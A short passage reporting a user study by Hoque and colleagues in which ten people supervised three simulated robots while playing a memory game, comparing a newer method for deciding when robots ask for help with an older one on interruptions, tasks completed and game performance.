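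Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With their method, participants received an average of 7.9 requests for help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With an older method, which requested help when it predicted that the person would choose a different action from the robot's, participants received 22.1 requests and the robots completed 3.0 tasks. Participants also found almost twice as many matching pairs in the game with the newer method. The two methods also requested help in different situations, so fewer interruptions may explain only part of the improvement.
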